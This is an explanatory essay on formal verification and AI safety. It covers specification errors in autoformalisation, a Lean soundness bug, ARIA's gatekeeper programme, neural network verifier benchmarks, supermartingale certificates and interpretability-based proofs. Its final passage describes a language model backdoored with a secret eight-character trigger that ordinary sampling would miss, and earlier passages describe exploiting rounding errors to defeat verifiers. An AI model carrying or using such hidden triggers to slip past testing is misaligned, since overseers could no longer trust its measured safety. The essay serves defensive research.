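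A reader can also be mistaken about which theorem the code proves. Among OpenAI's 290 or so papers with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 (13%) whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, so the 13% is not a rate of translation errors. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the informal and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

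### Measuring and catching the errors

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language. Its error rate is hard to measure because someone must judge whether each translation matches what was meant. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect figures for software, from experiments with the language model Claude Opus 4.7.

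They first reproduced an existing method in which the model writes a program in Dafny, which is then converted to Python. On 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether they halt, but not whether they give the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. A postcondition written directly into the program can also be good, so the other 98% of proofs were not necessarily worthless. However, the 99.1% acceptance rate is almost no evidence that the programs are correct.

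Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, in which AI agents write a separate specification and every program must be tied to it. The programs also had to pass the example tests in the task description. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. A wrong or weak specification is the most likely cause, though a faulty test or translation tool could also cause failures. The figures may undercount weak specifications, because a model can write a correct program even when the specification would have allowed a wrong one.

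Several methods catch some of these errors. The fastest is the structural check that produced the 1.9% figure, which takes under ten milliseconds per program. It finds missing postconditions, but it accepts a postcondition that refers to a definition every output satisfies.

A stronger check is to test the specification itself. Post2Exe, from another benchmark, turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. The faulty sorting specification would accept an empty list as the output for [3, 1, 3], and the developer would see the mistake. The method works only for cases that somebody thought to include, so a tester who forgot about repeated numbers would not notice that the specification also accepts the wrong output [1, 1, 3].

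In Vero, agents can submit a machine-checked proof that no program could meet a specification. These proofs exposed several errors in specifications that human reviewers had missed. They cannot expose a specification that is too weak, because some program does meet it.

Google DeepMind's researchers reintroduced two long-fixed vulnerabilities into copies of Signal's code, and the agents proved that each violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications rule out those two flaws, but weaker evidence that they rule out flaws nobody has found yet.

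Human review remains necessary, but experts make mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. A program proved to meet that specification would compute the wrong thing. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with Cryspen, the company behind the library, but its report gives the file and line, so others can check the claim.

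### The parts a program proof does not cover

Even with the right specification, a proof is about a mathematical description of the program rather than its physical execution on a chip. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what its guarantees assume to be correct, including the Rust compiler, the two tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's kernel and the specifications. The proofs do not cover side channels, such as differences in running time from which an attacker might infer a secret key.

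A bug in Lean shows how a program can behave differently from what a correct proof says about it. Some of Lean's basic operations have a logical definition, which proofs use, and separate compiled code, which the computer runs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026), a post for the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch between the two in the operation that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original.

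Ilunga used the mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof depends on native_decide, a Lean command that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an extra axiom. The error was outside Lean's kernel, and anyone who lists the proof's axioms will see the extra one. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

For mathematics, avoiding native_decide is enough. Verified software is more exposed because people run the compiled code. A developer could have correctly proved that a program returns nothing for a position beyond the end of a text, while the running program returned the whole text. An attacker might request such a position, though nobody is likely to do so by accident. The cryptographic project's trusted components also include native_decide, so a similar mismatch could in principle undermine its proofs directly.

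Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving properties of lower layers. The proofs for seL4, like those for Signal, extend to the binary code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. They still depend on a description of the processor. According to ARIA's call, such descriptions often exist only as hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that become apparent when two implementations disagree.

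Attackers can also target parts of a system that the proofs don't cover. In 2024 somebody planted a backdoor in liblzma, a widely used compression library, through its release and build process. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports proofs of memory safety for 22 of the library's functions. AI agents constructed the proofs, and people approved every change to the specifications. The proofs are useful because memory errors are the largest class of exploited flaws in C and C++ code, but they would not have stopped the backdoor.

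### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has been a practical test of the whole agenda. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it and was its first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA wanted success to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifier, which it called a "gatekeeper".

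In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

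The revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason. Its author, Ammann, who had taken over as director, judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The need there is urgent because AI is making attacks cheaper, and Dalrymple had noted that results come faster in information technology than in other fields. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

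ARIA's call argues that attacks through code alone are a bounded problem, because engineers can in principle specify everything the code may do. This excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that code-only attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

The change of course supports the expectation that AI would make proofs easy to produce, which happened sooner than the programme's designers had planned. It is not evidence that gatekeepers would work in open environments, because ARIA has turned first to the domain where the world model is simplest. Power grids and medical devices remain later ambitions. As proofs become easier, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the tooling money goes to helping people audit them.

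ARIA plans to combine proofs with adversarial testing. Its £20 million call provides for three to six teams to build and verify security software in eight-week cycles. In the seventh week of each cycle, an independent team with full access to the work tries to break it. ARIA includes this test because a specification may be incomplete and real attackers may use routes the designers left out. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and all are to finish by the end of November 2027.

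## Neural networks and uncertain environments

A trained neural network is also a program, but nobody designed its steps. The proof for insertion sort relied on an invariant that explains why the program works. A network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its constants, called parameters, come from training without any such explanation, so the verifier has only the numbers to work from.

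Neural network verification asks whether a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a permitted set Y:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For example, X might contain every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph of a stop sign, and Y might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first. Testing cannot cover all of X, because if an image has 1,000 pixels and each can take three values, X has about 10⁴⁷⁷ members.

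### Bounds and cases

Many networks use the function ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, at least one of the two terms is always zero, so y never exceeds 1.

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic computes a range for each term separately. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, but it is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5 because it does not account for both terms depending on the same x. Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 1, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The maximum of y is therefore 1.

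A better method keeps track of x by using straight lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split here. Passing such bounds through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation.

In larger networks, the lines also leave gaps, which tend to grow from layer to layer. The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound. It picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It sets aside every case in which the bounds prove the requirement and splits the rest again. With k undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

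Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so this difficulty is not just a weakness of one method. A fast method for all such networks would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other hard problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. One can prove this by turning a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Part of the network computes whether the formula is true, and another part rules out values other than 0 and 1. For instance, the expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network can then produce a forbidden output only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula.

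### What the best verifiers can handle

The theorem is about the worst case, and verifiers do much better on many practical networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

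| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
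| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance problems show the field's progress. They originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and their designers had already simplified them, yet they are harder to verify. This is partly because transformers multiply varying quantities by one another, which loosens the bounds, and partly because the designers had removed the easy problems.

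Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. In one case, developers trained classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories to withstand changes of about 3% of the brightness range in every pixel. The classifiers labelled only 57–58% of unaltered photographs correctly. Verification confirmed that the label was both correct and stable under such changes for about 35% of the photographs.

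Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times and NeuralSAT 94 times. Agate's developer attributes its errors partly to a last-minute bug. The winner's single error came on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from standard search methods.

The true number of errors may be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, while the next best tool proved only 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed here because the benchmark's designers had excluded problems for which they could find counterexamples.

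### The distance to language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models.

Stating a useful property to verify is an even greater obstacle. A small change to a photograph rarely alters what it shows, so it is reasonable to require that nearly identical images get the same label. Text has no equally simple measure of similarity, since adding "not" to a medical instruction reverses its meaning.

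The competition's two sentence classifiers illustrate the problem. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generated variations of each sentence with the same meaning, converted these too, and found the smallest box containing them all. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

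It proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. A violation may not matter, because the point where it occurs need not correspond to any sentence. A proof does not cover rephrasings that fall outside the box. It also assumes that the conversion is correct, although the model that performs it is far larger than the 4,000-parameter classifier. To verify a chatbot's full answer, developers would also need a formal definition of "harmless", and nobody has one.

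### Rounding errors and checkable certificates

Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. A network adds up thousands of products, so its output can depend on the order of the additions. *TAO* (2025) notes that this order can vary between deployed systems, and that networks verified over the real numbers can fail when a computer runs them.

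Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that attackers can exploit rounding errors. They efficiently found inputs that violated one verifier's robustness claims, and built networks that made another give wrong results. A sound verifier must therefore account for rounding in both the network and its own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains why the proof must also match the number format and order of operations on the machine that will run the network. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

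Rounding also complicated the competition's scoring. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes a proof only if it meets the specification exactly in a fixed reference environment, although the organisers concede that this environment also rounds.

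A verifier could also supply a proof certificate. Branch and bound produces a list of cases, with a bound for each. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the certificate would consist of two cases, and a checker would confirm that they cover the whole range and that the bound is 1 in both. As with Lean's kernel, users would need to trust only the checker, not the complicated search. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate may be very long if the search needed many cases, and a proof in exact arithmetic still has to account for rounding in the deployed network.

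### Certificates for random dynamics

So far the network has run only once. A controller acts again and again, in an environment that includes chance events such as gusts of wind, and small risks could add up. Engineers can bound the total risk with a supermartingale certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
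- From any state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V at the start.

Suppose a robot starts one centimetre from its dock, and there is a staircase 1,000 centimetres from the dock. At each step the robot moves one centimetre towards the dock or away from it, with equal probability, and it stops if it reaches the dock. Let V be the distance from the dock divided by 1,000. V is never negative and equals 1 at the staircase. On average, V stays the same from one step to the next, because the two moves cancel out. At the start V = 0.001, so the robot has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching the staircase.

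To prove the bound, we follow the system for t steps, stopping early if it reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of V at the end is at most its starting value, because no step raises V on average. This expected value is also at least the probability that the system became unsafe, because V is at least 1 in the runs that reach an unsafe state and never negative in the others. That probability is therefore at most the starting value of V, for every t.

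Unlike the earlier figure of (1 − ε)ⁿ, this bound doesn't weaken with time, but it holds only if the world model is right. If the world model allows several probability distributions for the next state, the third condition must hold for all of them.

Finding the certificate function V is usually the hard part. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods scale poorly to large or continuous sets of states. They prove that, with suitable rewards, reinforcement learning's usual estimate of future reward can be converted into a certificate. Their experiments used a small grid world, where they could compute the values by solving equations. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that trains the controller and a neural-network certificate together, because no certificate can prove an unsafe controller safe.

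A learned V may meet the conditions at every state in the training data but violate them at states in between. The verifier must therefore check that the expected change in V is not positive from any state, which it can do by combining V, the controller and the dynamics into one large function. This is the network verification problem again, with the whole state space as the input set and an added average over random events.

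The 2026 competition included a version of this task without randomness, based on nine common control problems. The systems have two to six state variables, and the combined networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved the property in six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples in the other six. A separate benchmark models a flying drone's dynamics with a small neural network that approximates its equations of motion. A proof there applies to the approximation, so a guarantee about the original equations would still require a bound on the network's error.

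Operators can also test a certificate while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that V will rise more than the certificate allows. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100 units. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make money on average, so the monitor's wealth is itself a supermartingale and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

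One of their examples is a robot that slips backwards a quarter of the time on flat ground, but more often on a slope. If the certificate assumes flat ground, the extra slips on the slope tend to increase the monitor's wealth. An alarm from the monitor could trigger a backup system like the one Ammann proposes, but the guarantee only limits false alarms and doesn't ensure that a real alarm comes in time.

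### Shorter proofs through understanding

Branch and bound does not require an understanding of how a network works. Another approach is to gain that understanding and use it in the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Running all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs is feasible and proves a model's accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with input length.

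Gross and colleagues found that the models give larger numbers more attention, with a weight about 3.4 times as high for each step up, and then copy what they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This allowed a shorter proof, because a model that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the sequences that mix them.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
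|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst for each group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention weights and the path that bypasses attention | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. With even shorter proofs, the bound falls quickly, because the explanation is only approximately right and the proof must assume that everything it leaves out has the worst possible effect. Many small errors actually cancel out, but a short proof can't rely on this without showing why they do. When Gross and colleagues bounded the leftover errors more crudely, the last figure dropped to 0.0003%.

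Later work extended the method to other parts of a network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a ReLU layer in models that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This gave them a meaningful error bound without running every input. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful guarantee, so a proof can also show that an explanation is incomplete.

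These proofs required researchers to study each kind of model by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this work with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activity in all its layers with a single list of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model. Each layer can magnify the error from the one before, and if every layer could double it, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024.

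In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) pursue the more limited aim of certifying that a pattern in a transformer's attention persists for all inputs near a given example. This makes an explanation more reliable, but a developer would still have to show that the pattern makes the output safe.

### What sampling can establish

Sampling works on networks of any size and doesn't require understanding them. Suppose testers draw n inputs independently and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. This drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

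Random sampling is hard to improve on for estimating average accuracy. On the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, 10,000 random sequences would normally be enough to show an accuracy of at least 98% with 95% confidence. The best of the shorter proofs established an accuracy of at least 95.3%, but with certainty.

Researchers are also looking for ways to calculate a network's average behaviour from its parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents such a method for wide networks with random parameters. Trained networks remain an open problem. The method produces an estimate rather than a sound bound, so it would not meet level 9 of the verifier scale.

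The 3/n rule applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. SobolBox, a competition entrant, samples a network's outputs and searches near the most extreme ones for violations. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, although its developer acknowledges that this conclusion is unsound. On one set of image generators, two of its answers were wrong.

An attacker makes the problem much worse. Suppose someone has trained a language model to misbehave whenever a message contains a particular eight-character code. If testers ran three million ordinary conversations, the code would almost certainly not appear, and they would report a failure rate below one in a million. But anyone who knew the code could make the model fail every time.
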